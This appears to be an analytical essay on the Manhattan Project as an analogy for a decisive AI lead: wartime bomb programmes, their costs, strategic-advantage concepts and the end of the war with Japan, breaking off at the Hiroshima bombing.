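# The Manhattan Project as a model for a decisive and lasting lead in AI

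## What the comparison claims

The Manhattan Project was the secret programme in which the United States, with help from Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs. The US Army ran it from 1942. At its peak it employed about a thousandth of the American population, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). The project tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two more on Japan in August. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

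Some people who build, fund or study artificial intelligence think that advanced AI could repeat this pattern. One project would gather the talent and money, build it first, and then hold a power that nobody else had. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk to ask whether the firm should start "a Manhattan Project for AI", so that someone other than Google would build it first. The exchange, included in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection of messages from a later lawsuit and OpenAI's blog, led to the founding of OpenAI that December. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which monitors what trade with China means for American security, publicly recommended a programme to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), modelled on the Manhattan Project, in its annual report to Congress. *Superintelligence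 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

### What an atomic bomb needs

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes a uranium nucleus, the nucleus breaks into two large pieces and releases energy and two or three more neutrons. If, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows exponentially in a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two more, then after about eighty rounds the reaction has split as many atoms as a kilogram of uranium contains. In a bomb, this takes roughly a millionth of a second.

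The principle behind the bomb was public by the spring of 1939, and the hard part was getting the material. Only one form of natural uranium, uranium-235, can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and it makes up 0.7 per cent of the metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so chemical methods cannot separate them. Engineers have to use the very small difference in mass to separate them atom by atom, in enormous plants. Ord puts the cost of this separation at about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project budget.

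The second route uses plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from some of its uranium-238. Chemists can extract the plutonium because it is a different element. Uranium-235 and plutonium are the two fissile materials, the explosive substances of a bomb. Uranium-235 allows a fairly simple design, in which a charge fires one piece of metal down a barrel into another, making a mass large enough for a runaway chain reaction. Plutonium needs a more difficult design, implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of metal from all sides at once. The Americans pursued both routes in parallel.

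### What a frontier lab does

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The best-known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model is a very large network of simple arithmetic operations, and the numbers that govern those operations are its weights. At first the weights are random. During training, the lab's computers run the network on large amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this for weeks or months on many thousands of specialised chips. Labs need computing power, usually called compute, both to train a model and to run it for users.

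Training produces a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, although they still need compute to run it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others guard the weights as their most valuable secret, together with the training methods, or algorithms, that produced them. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and found that writers who apply nuclear policy to AI often look for a counterpart to fissile material. They tend to settle on advanced chips, which are physical, scarce and hard to make.

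Forecasts about AI use the term superintelligence for AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. An intelligence explosion is the rapid progress that would result if AI systems did the research that improves AI, since each generation would speed up work on the next. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this process are arguably visible already, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering at AI companies.

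### Four ways of being ahead

A lead is the time between one project reaching a given capability and its nearest rival reaching it. In the historical cases that the philosopher Nick Bostrom collected for *Superintelligence* (2014), leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, according to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) chapter summary for an online reading group.

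A monopoly is the period in which only one actor has a capability. The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted as long as the American lead over the Soviet Union, because the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. In AI, a lead can outlast a monopoly because models keep improving. A lab may lose its monopoly on one level of capability after a few months but have a better model by then, so it stays in the lead even though each monopoly is short.

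Superiority means having more or better of something that rivals also have. After its monopoly on atomic weapons ended in August 1949, the United States still had superiority because it had many more bombs. The 1991 Gulf War shows how much superiority can achieve without a monopoly. Iraq had tanks, aircraft and the fourth-largest army in the world, but the American-led coalition destroyed that army in a ground war of a hundred hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. These figures come from *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He attributes the result to a technological lead of twenty to thirty years.

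The fourth term, decisive strategic advantage, is Bostrom's. Grace summarizes it as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Victory over Iraq does not meet this standard, and neither does the power to destroy other countries, since a state that can ruin its rivals may still be unable to make them obey. The advantage required also depends on how strong the opposition is. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might be insufficient today.

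A long lead need not be decisive. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, but the Soviet Union remained an independent great power and built its own bomb. It is harder to find a historical case of a very short lead that was decisive on a world scale, but one could arise if AI capability grew fast enough. If two labs are on the same path, three months apart, and capability doubles every year on some suitable measure, the leader is about 19 per cent better than the follower. If it doubles every two weeks, the leader is about ninety times better. Aschenbrenner has the faster case in mind when he writes that during an intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

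An actor can have a decisive advantage and not use it, which makes the American case harder to interpret. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether the United States had such an advantage. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, but chose not to. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and might have responded to the destruction of a few cities by sending its troops across the rest of Europe.

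*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two tiers of advantage from AI-enabled weapons. A weapon in the lower tier, such as a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, would give sweeping superiority, but the victim could still retaliate with nuclear missiles. In the upper tier, which the paper calls a "strategic monopoly" on power, one state has complete control and its rivals are subject to its will. Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage. The word "monopoly" can be confusing here, because this is a much stronger condition than being the only one to own a machine.

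### The four claims

People who cite the Manhattan Project as a model for AI are making at least four claims, though they usually present them as one. Each could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Concentration brings a project in first. A programme that puts the best people, ample money and the scarce inputs under one direction will beat rivals that ration or scatter theirs.
2. First arrival opens a large gap. The winner is then far ahead in what it can do, and not merely a little earlier.
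3. The gap converts into power. The holder can use it to make other states or companies do what they would otherwise refuse to do.
4. The gap lasts. Rivals cannot soon close it by their own research, by theft or by purchase.

In the wartime case, concentration meant a crash programme that spent money freely to save time, for example by trying several methods at once. In AI it mostly means concentrating compute. *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that merely consolidating existing compute in one organisation would probably bring forward the growth of the largest training runs by about a year. Whether a year is enough to come first depends on what everybody else is doing.

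According to *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Bostrom and colleagues, 2014), the first atomic bomb had about a thousand times the destructive power of other weapons, and hydrogen bombs multiplied that by a thousand again. AI has had no single jump like this so far, and those who expect a large gap in capability expect it to come from an intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) raises the possibility that if progress is smoother, no single step in capability will give a decisive advantage.

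Conversion is the step in which a technical achievement has to become political power. A bomb is already a weapon, though gaining power from it still requires aircraft, bases and a government willing to threaten its use. An AI model is a file, and in the usual account it would yield power through other inventions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sets out the view that sufficiently advanced AI would produce novel weapons and defences, which its owner could use to gain a decisive strategic advantage. On this view, somebody has to design, manufacture and deploy the weapons before the rival catches up.

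How long a lead must last therefore depends on how quickly the leading state can convert it into lasting control. A state that could disarm its rivals in a month would need a gap of only a month, because it could then forbid them to continue. If the same state needed ten years to build the necessary forces, a four-year gap would give it some prestige and a larger arsenal, but not a lasting lead. Theft can also shorten the gap, because stolen weights give a rival the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no one is likely to gain a huge advantage in capability if labs cannot prevent such theft.

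The historical and present-day cases bear on different claims. The rival bomb programmes of the Second World War test whether concentrating resources helps a country get there first. Japan's surrender and the diplomacy of 1945 to 1949 test what a monopoly can achieve, and the Soviet bomb tests how long one lasts. The record of AI labs since about 2020 is mostly evidence about how large leads are and how long they last. It contains much less evidence about whether a lead can be turned into dominance, because no lab or state has yet tried to dominate its rivals with a better model.

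### A company's lead and a state's lead

The Manhattan Project belonged to a government. Private firms and universities did much of the work under contract, but the army owned the bombs and the president decided on their use. Companies, by contrast, build today's leading AI models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes the state's small role in AI development as a break from the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. The comparison often leaves out this difference, and Rendall and colleagues include both possibilities when they report the argument that superintelligence could let "a state or non-state actor" take over the world.

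In 2015, Altman proposed a Manhattan Project for AI run by a nonprofit. His plan, in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, was for a group of seven to ten people to start the work and a foundation to own the technology. In doubtful cases, five named people would decide how to use it for the good of the world. The fear behind the plan was of a company, Google's AI lab DeepMind. Musk wrote in February 2016 that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won. In a later message, which The Tech Emails Files list as a lawsuit exhibit, two of Musk's co-founders agreed with him that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

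In *IV. The Project*, another essay in *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. It might use contracts like those it has with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and the leading labs might merge more or less voluntarily. He thinks no startup could protect superintelligence from Chinese espionage, and that chief executives should not command what he expects to be the most powerful weapon in existence.

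A country and a company that lead in AI have different rivals. Suppose that two American labs are one month apart and the best Chinese lab is nine months behind the first. The United States then leads China by nine months, while the leading lab leads its nearest rival by one month. Citing the nine-month lead as evidence that a single company could dominate, or the one-month lead as evidence that no country could, confuses the two. The national lead is also of little military use to a government that can neither direct the labs nor obtain their models.

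States and companies also differ in their means. A state can add a new technology to its armed forces, courts, taxes and diplomats, while a company has revenue and whatever its models can do, and is subject to a government that can regulate or seize it. Bostrom allowed for this by distinguishing the people who work on a project from the people who control it. Grace, summarizing him, added that large powers that foresee an intelligence explosion may want to monitor the projects or take them over. In the discussion of the American monopoly, Grace granted that the United States might plausibly have dominated the world with its bombs, but thought any small group inside the project would have found it hard to do the same.

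## Why the United States built the bomb first, 1939 to 1945

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all worked on an atomic bomb during the Second World War, but only the United States finished one before the war ended. Ord treats this as something of a natural experiment. All five countries started from the same published physics, so their different results help show which obstacles were hardest.

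The comparison covers only five countries, one of which succeeded, and the United States differed from the others in several ways at once. It had more money, industry and physicists, its factories were not under threat from enemy bombers, and it alone concentrated its resources on the bomb. The comparison is therefore good evidence on whether a country could get a bomb by 1945 without a crash programme, but not on whether one crash programme would beat another, because only the United States ran one.

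Ord divides the work of building a bomb into required steps and steps that have alternatives. Every programme needed the basic physics, a major political commitment and a working design. For the fissile material, a country could choose uranium-235 or plutonium. Several possible methods could separate uranium-235, and two kinds of reactor could make plutonium. A country that failed with one alternative could still succeed with another. The American programme spent a good deal of its money on keeping alternatives open.

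### From a committee to a crash programme

The science behind the bomb was public from the start. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published almost immediately. Within about a week of the news, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each saw that it might allow a chain reaction. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of the chain reaction in 1933 and kept quiet about it, tried to persuade the others to keep quiet too. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April 1939 it published a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later, the Germans held a secret meeting on the subject.

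Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany was probably working on uranium. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), the US Department of Energy's history, describes the president's response as quick but cautious. In October 1939 Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. By Ord's count, it spent only about $15 million on the subject in the three years to September 1942.

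Part of the trouble was that American physicists were mostly thinking about reactors, which run on slow neutrons because these split uranium-235 more readily. In March 1940 the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, written by two refugee physicists in Britain, explained why slow neutrons could not make a useful bomb (Frisch and Peierls, 1940). With slow neutrons, the reaction needs at least a ten-thousandth of a second to grow appreciably. In that time the uranium heats up, bursts its container and expands until the neutrons escape, having released about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. In nearly pure uranium-235, fast neutrons could split the atoms, and the reaction would grow in about four billionths of a second, releasing much of the energy before the metal could fly apart.

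Frisch and Peierls estimated the critical mass, the smallest amount of material in which a chain reaction can sustain itself. Neutrons appear throughout a ball of metal but escape only through its surface, so a large enough ball keeps enough of them to sustain the reaction. Frisch and Peierls assumed that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimetres, on average, before hitting a nucleus. They calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimetres. A uranium ball of that size weighs about 600 grams.

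According to *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024), this figure was far too low, although the analysis was fundamentally sound. The critical mass grows with the cube of the radius, so a moderate error in the radius becomes a large error in the mass. The mistake probably helped the case for a bomb, because a government that might have balked at separating tens of kilograms could more easily imagine separating one kilogram.

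The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. The MAUD Committee (1941) reported that its members had started "with more skepticism than belief" but now thought a bomb was practicable and likely to be decisive in the war. They estimated that 25 pounds of uranium-235 would do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant that could supply three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee understood that the Americans were putting most of their effort into uranium as a source of power.

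In Washington, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran Roosevelt's wartime science agency, wanted a reason to spend more. He had asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, but its reports of May and July 1941 both disappointed him. The May report gave no date for a bomb beyond ruling out one before 1945, and it discussed a bomb only in connection with slow neutrons. A draft of the MAUD report reached Bush a few days after the July report, and Gosling treats it as the turning point. Ord gives more credit to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, who flew over to find out why nobody had replied. Oliphant found that Briggs had filed the report without showing it to his scientists, and took the case directly to Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Both accounts may be right, since Bush got his copy separately, from a liaison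 office in London.

Bush saw Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to build one. A third review by the National Academy of Sciences (1941) followed on 6 November. Its physicists did not know how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, so they calculated two cases. In the likelier case, a bare ball of uranium-235 would need a radius of 7 centimetres and weigh about 26 kilograms. In the other, it would weigh about 720 kilograms. A thick shell that scattered escaping neutrons back would halve the radius, reducing the masses to roughly 3 and 90 kilograms. The committee therefore told Bush that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms. It estimated that a separation plant would cost $50 million to $100 million and everything else perhaps $30 million, and thought that bombs might be available in three or four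 years.

A month later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. In January 1942 Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. In March he told Bush to push for speed as well as development. The Army took over, and in September it put General Leslie Groves in charge, with the highest priority for scarce materials. Over the next three years the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the work as it had in the previous three. Oppenheimer became scientific director of a new weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The *Groves-Conant Letter* (Groves and Conant, 1943) set out the terms of his appointment. Ord thinks the leadership of Groves and Oppenheimer may have been the most important individual contribution.

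### How the project bought time

Barak (2023) writes in *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* that when the project had to choose between approaches A, B and C, it repeatedly pursued all three so that it could go ahead even if two failed. It did this first with the fissile material, building factories for both uranium-235 and plutonium.

For the uranium route, the project's managers then had to choose a way to enrich uranium, which means raising its share of uranium-235. Scientists had proposed several methods, but none had yet worked on an industrial scale.

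- The electromagnetic method sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more, so that the two kinds land in separate collectors. By Gosling's account, one laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to separate a gram. Lawrence converted a much larger machine to the purpose, and the project then built a whole plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. When copper ran short, the US Treasury lent it 15,000 tons of silver.
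- Gaseous diffusion pumps a uranium gas through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, so the gas becomes richer in uranium-235 with each of a great many repetitions. The main difficulty was making a barrier that the gas would not corrode.
- A centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards. Many scientists at first thought this the best hope, and it received much of the early money, but the engineers ran into practical trouble and the project dropped it.
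- Thermal diffusion puts liquid uranium hexafluoride between a hot pipe and a cold one. The lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise to the top. The Uranium Committee had looked at this method in 1940 and decided against it.

Very late in the war, the project's engineers realised that these methods worked best at different stages of enrichment, so they stopped treating them as rivals and used them in series. Thermal diffusion could not produce weapons-grade uranium but was efficient for the first step. The other two plants enriched the material further, and the electromagnetic plant worked well even at high purity.

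Experts failed to predict which routes to a bomb would work. According to *The MAUD Report*, a history page from the US Energy Department's OSTI, the MAUD Committee recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed plutonium, thermal diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the centrifuge. Three of those four routes contributed to the bombs of 1945.

The project also saved time by building plants before it had finished the research. *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, a plan for a plutonium plant in Washington State, gives an expected output of about a pound a day. That was about 250,000 times all the plutonium that laboratories had made by September 1943. An earlier edition of Gosling's history, *The Manhattan Project: Making the Atomic Bomb*, describes how engineers fixed the designs of the production plants while research on three unproven processes was still going on, knowing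 that later findings would force changes. They also skipped the pilot plants that a manufacturer would normally build, which led to shutdowns and constant troubleshooting. Plutonium was a partial exception, since the project built an intermediate-sized reactor at Oak Ridge, which was ready in October 1943.

The plutonium route then ran into a physical problem. In a reactor, some of the plutonium absorbs an extra neutron and turns into plutonium-240, which tends to start the chain reaction too early. A gun-type plutonium bomb would fizzle because it brings the pieces of plutonium together too slowly. Implosion is faster, and luckily the laboratory had already considered it, but in 1944 it had to make it work. The explosives had to act like lenses and focus the blast evenly on a ball of plutonium, and a device at the centre, also difficult to build, had to release neutrons at the right moment.

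Ord thinks implosion would probably not have been possible in time without three experts, John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. He also suggests that it may have helped that the physicists didn't foresee the problem with plutonium-240 earlier, because they might then have given up on plutonium, which turned out to be the cheaper route.

Some months before the first test, Groves wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* that scientific difficulties had ended his hopes of having an implosion bomb ready by late spring. He was planning around the uranium gun bomb, and expected the first around 1 August 1945 and a second only towards the end of the year. In the end, the project finished its first gun bomb and its first implosion bomb within three days of each other.

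### What it cost

Nearly all accounts of the cost derive from Hewlett and Anderson (1962), who had access to classified files when they wrote *The New World*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission took over the project's work after the war. The table shows their figures up to the end of 1945, in the dollars of the time, as Wellerstein (2013) reproduces them in *The price of the Manhattan Project*. The last column gives the share of each item spent on plant, which probably means construction and other one-off costs.

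| Item | Cost ($ million) | Share of total | Spent on plant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Oak Ridge, total | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| – Gaseous diffusion plant | 512 | 27% | 89% |
| – Electromagnetic plant | 478 | 25% | 63% |
| – Thermal diffusion plant | 16 | 1% | 68% |
| – Test plutonium plant and laboratories | 27 | 1% | 44% |
| – Headquarters and utilities | 156 | 8% | 65% |
| Hanford plutonium plant | 390 | 21% | 87% |
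| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

More than four fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, mainly to make fissile material. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received 4 per cent. Ord puts construction at about two thirds of the spending, but the figures in the table put it closer to three quarters. He also estimates that the uranium-235 route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs. With hindsight, the United States could have built Hanford alone and saved most of the money, but in 1942 nobody knew which route would work.

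Ord puts the total cost up to the end of the war in August 1945 at $1.83 billion. This includes $76 million for modifying bombers and training their crews, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists that item among figures in 1996 dollars. In wartime dollars it comes to about $7 million, which lowers the total to about $1.76 billion. Wellerstein and Barak both use the round figure of $2 billion.

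Ord gives two figures for the project's peak share of American GDP, a two-thousandth and 0.4 per cent, the second of which is eight times the first. His data support the larger figure. He puts the whole programme at 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP, with 51 per cent of the spending in 1944, which makes that year's share a little under 0.4 per cent. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), using Hewlett and Anderson's data, also gives a peak of 0.4 per cent of GDP, along with 1 per cent of federal spending, but it takes 1946 as the peak year, while Ord and Brookings both say 1944.

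The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944. Working conditions were bad and many left, so about half a million people worked on it at some point. It used about 0.9 per cent of the country's electricity, according to records that Wellerstein cites. The project was affordable for a country at war. Ord calculates that it cost as much in total as nine days of American war spending, and that the United States spent three times as much on tanks.

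As one would expect of a crash programme, the early estimates were much more accurate on time than on cost. In November 1941 the Academy's committee expected bombs in three or four years, and the first test came after three years and eight months. The same committee expected separation to cost at most $100 million, but the three enrichment plants cost about $1 billion. In December 1942 Bush estimated that the whole project would cost $400 million, about a fifth of the final bill.

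### Why the other four fell short

Germany had an early start. Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin, and the army began a secret project in the spring of 1939. By July 1940 German physicists had realised that a reactor could produce a new element suitable for a bomb. To build a reactor they needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing too many. The candidates were graphite and heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. The Germans measured graphite's neutron absorption wrongly, perhaps because their sample was impure, so they ruled it out and never discovered the mistake.

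That left heavy water, and the world's main plant for it was in Norway. Germany captured the plant in 1940, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it and destroyed its stocks. For most of the war, the German physicists also arranged their uranium in layers, which works less well than a lattice of separate lumps spread through the moderator. Szilard had worked out the lattice in July 1939. The Germans tried one in February 1945, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived, and came very close to a self-sustaining reaction. The Americans had achieved one in Chicago in December 1942.

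These errors slowed the laboratories, but they do not explain why Germany never built the factories. In June 1942 the German leadership decided against a full programme. The armaments minister, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and other weapons needed the materials and workers. Wellerstein thinks that Germany's failure to reach the industrial stage matters much more than any gap in its physicists' understanding. The two may be connected, though. Ord suggests that slow progress with the reactor may have contributed to the project's loss of priority.

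The German estimate of how long a bomb would take was almost the same as the one the Americans had received seven months earlier, but it led to the opposite decision. It was also sensible. The United States needed 34 months from Groves's appointment to the first test. At that pace, a German programme starting in June 1942 would have finished in April 1945, the month Hitler killed himself, and it would have had to build its plants under Allied bombing.

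In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans, and their theoretical work persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible. But the MAUD Committee was already struggling to find enough scientists, and Britain could not spare the industry for enormous plants while it was fighting for survival. The British reluctantly accepted American leadership and sent scientists to every Manhattan Project site. They had also made the same mistake about graphite as the Germans, but it did little harm because the Americans told them about it and were building the reactors anyway.

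The Soviet Union had an official nuclear programme from 1939. Its physicists measured graphite correctly and realised that a bomb needed fast neutrons, but they considered only reactors in which the uranium and the moderator formed a uniform mixture. They correctly calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, so a reactor seemed out of reach. The German invasion of 1941 then made the work a low priority. When it resumed in 1943, it had about 20 scientists, 30 support staff and a couple of tonnes of uranium, while a graphite reactor needs about 50 tonnes. Soviet spies supplied the idea of a better reactor that year, but the programme did not get the uranium and factories it needed until later.

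Japan's programme grew quickly to about 100 researchers in 1941, and by the end of the war its scientists had built several cyclotrons, machines for research on atomic nuclei. But the programme lacked uranium, and growing shortages of other resources kept it from being a high priority. France, whose physicists had published some of the most important early results, dropped out when Germany occupied it in June 1940.

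### What money bought and what it could not

Ord divides the work into "insight", the sudden progress a few talented people can make, and "grind", the steady progress that comes from money and ordinary labour. The two overlap, but the distinction helps explain why the United States built the bomb first. Britain had the insight for a uranium bomb but could not afford the grind. Germany had part of the insight but chose not to fund the rest of the work. The United States got some of its most important early insight from Britain and had enough money to act on it.

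Scientific work made up about 8 per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost, a share that greatly understates its importance. Scientists were cheap to hire, but no country could produce many more elite physicists in the six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the end of the war. The United States had a large network of well-funded universities. It also had many of the Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe, and their departure weakened the German programme. Between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists took part in the American effort, according to an estimate the Atomic Heritage Foundation gave Ord.

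The Manhattan Project's money made up for some missing technical insight. The centrifuge is the best example. The wartime engineers settled on a basic design too early and adjusted only its details, so they missed what would have been by far the cheapest way to enrich uranium. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges to work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and the result was about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. A poorer country would have needed the cheaper method, but the project succeeded without it because it could pay for several expensive ones.

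Building the bomb also required a major commitment, which was a large gamble for any government. Ord compares the decision to an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays and only the winner gets anything. Before 1945 no government knew how much a bomb would cost, or whether any amount would be enough, and a government that spent too little would lose everything it had spent. Roosevelt approved the project before anyone had achieved a chain reaction, when the world's supply of separated uranium-235 was minuscule.

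This is one kind of fairly strong evidence that concentration brings a project in first. None of the four countries that kept their programmes small came near to a bomb during the war, even when their physics was good. Concentration also seems to be why the United States had no competitor when it got the bomb. Barak argues that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later, and probably in several countries at about the same time, because a new technology becomes much cheaper to develop over time. If he is right, the high price the United States paid partly bought it years without a competitor.

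### The race with Germany

The people who started the American programme believed they were racing Hitler. Some recent writers on AI risk think this race was largely imaginary. Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942, three months before Groves took charge of the American one, and neither Japan nor the Soviet Union had a serious wartime effort. On this view, the scientists' main achievement was to bring nuclear weapons into the world perhaps a decade earlier. Without a world war and the fear of a German bomb, the United States would have found it hard to justify spending 0.4 per cent of GDP on one weapon. If the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, international control might have had a better chance. This last claim is speculative, and Barak's prediction that several nuclear powers would have emerged together suggests that a worse outcome was also possible.

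In 1942, nobody in Washington or London could know how close Germany was to a bomb. Fission had been discovered in Germany, which had since set aside much of a leading research institute in Berlin for uranium research and gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water. Frisch and Peierls admitted in 1940 that they had no information about German work on a bomb, but they still thought Britain should start at once. They argued that no shelter could protect people from such a weapon, so the only effective defence was the threat to retaliate with a similar one, and it would be too late to start building it once Germany had its own. Even a modest chance of a German bomb would have justified great expense, and the Manhattan Project was small compared with the rest of the war effort.

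The Allies could have tried harder to find out about the German programme. Frisch and Peierls suggested some inexpensive checks, such as watching the uranium mines under German control, tracking German purchases of uranium abroad, and finding out the whereabouts of Klaus Clusius, who had invented what they considered the best method of isotope separation. Ord finds it surprising that the Americans and British spied so little on the German programme, since fear of it was one of their main reasons for building a bomb and they put so much effort into attacking the heavy water plant.

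A mistaken belief about Germany can explain why the United States started the project, but not why the work continued after the project's leaders had learned the truth. In 1944 an American intelligence mission, Alsos, dispelled the fear of a German bomb. Late that year the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned from a British colleague at Los Alamos that there was no German programme to deter, and he left the project. He was the only scientist to leave for that reason, and officials threatened him with deportation if he told the others why. By then the project had spent most of its money, and the work continued through Germany's surrender in May 1945.

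This history also limits how far the bomb supports the first claim. The Americans came first by a wide margin partly because no other country was making a full effort. If Germany had made one from 1942, the margin might have been much narrower, and the outcome might have depended as much on bombing raids and graphite samples as on budgets.

### A model for other projects?

People have since called for a "new Manhattan Project" for cancer, solar power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that people use the phrase to mean a big government investment in science and forget what the project was like. Most of the work was engineering and construction, carried out jointly by the military, civilian officials, industrial contractors and academic scientists. He thinks the effort would have failed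 if any one of them had been missing.

He objects mainly to the secrecy. Bush told Roosevelt that it would be "ruinous" to defend the budget before a congressional committee, so the early money came from the president's discretionary funds. Members of Congress who asked about the project were scolded, including Harry Truman, then a senator. With so little scrutiny, the cost could rise to five times Bush's estimate without a public argument, and the project's purpose could change too. The bomb began as a deterrent against a German one, but those in charge came to assume, mostly without discussion, that they would use it whether or not the enemy had one. Fewer than a dozen people took part in decisions about wartime policy. The secrecy also did not work very well, since Soviet spies had penetrated the project.

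Some of this criticism concerns democracy more than effectiveness, and a defender of the project could answer that it did produce a bomb on time. Wellerstein himself calls the achievement "near-miraculous", though he would accept another such project only in response to a threat comparable to a Nazi atomic bomb. But he also criticizes the project on practical grounds. In its haste, the government gave little thought to what would follow the war, and the United States emerged with no coherent policy on atomic energy and a mistaken belief that its monopoly could last a long time.

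Another difficulty, according to the Congressional Research Service, is that concentrated spending works best on problems with a single clear goal and a customer that does not need the product to make money. The Manhattan Project had both, with the government as its only customer. So did the Apollo programme, which had to land astronauts on the Moon and bring them back. It also took about 0.4 per cent of GDP in its peak year. Federal research on energy technology after the 1973 oil crisis had several goals, some of them in conflict, and had to produce things that private companies would want to buy. By 2008 it had cost $118 billion, against $22 billion for the Manhattan Project (both in 2008 dollars), and most observers considered it less successful.

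## What the bomb did to the end of the war with Japan

By August 1945 Japan had lost most of its navy, American bombers had burned many of its cities, and its ally Germany had surrendered. The atomic bomb may have decided when Japan gave up and whether the Americans had to invade first, but it did not decide who would win. In July the American and British chiefs of staff were planning for organised resistance to end on 15 November 1946, according to Chijiwa's *Reconsidering the Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki by the United States*. It ended fifteen months earlier, nine days after the first bomb. But the Soviet Union also attacked Japan during those nine days, and historians have argued ever since about whether the bombs or the Soviet attack mattered more.

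Japan's leaders had two hopes left that summer. One was Ketsu Go, a plan Frank describes in *Ending the Asia-Pacific War*. The army would inflict such heavy casualties on the first American landing that the United States would offer terms. The other hope was that the Soviet Union, which was still neutral towards Japan, would mediate a peace. On 26 July the Allies demanded unconditional surrender in the Potsdam Declaration, which did not mention a new weapon or promise that the emperor could stay. Stalin had not signed it, which encouraged the Japanese to keep hoping for help from Moscow.

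### From Hiroshima to surrender

All times are Japanese.

- 6 August: An American aircraft drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Its yield is about 13 kilotons, the energy of 13,000 tons of TNT.
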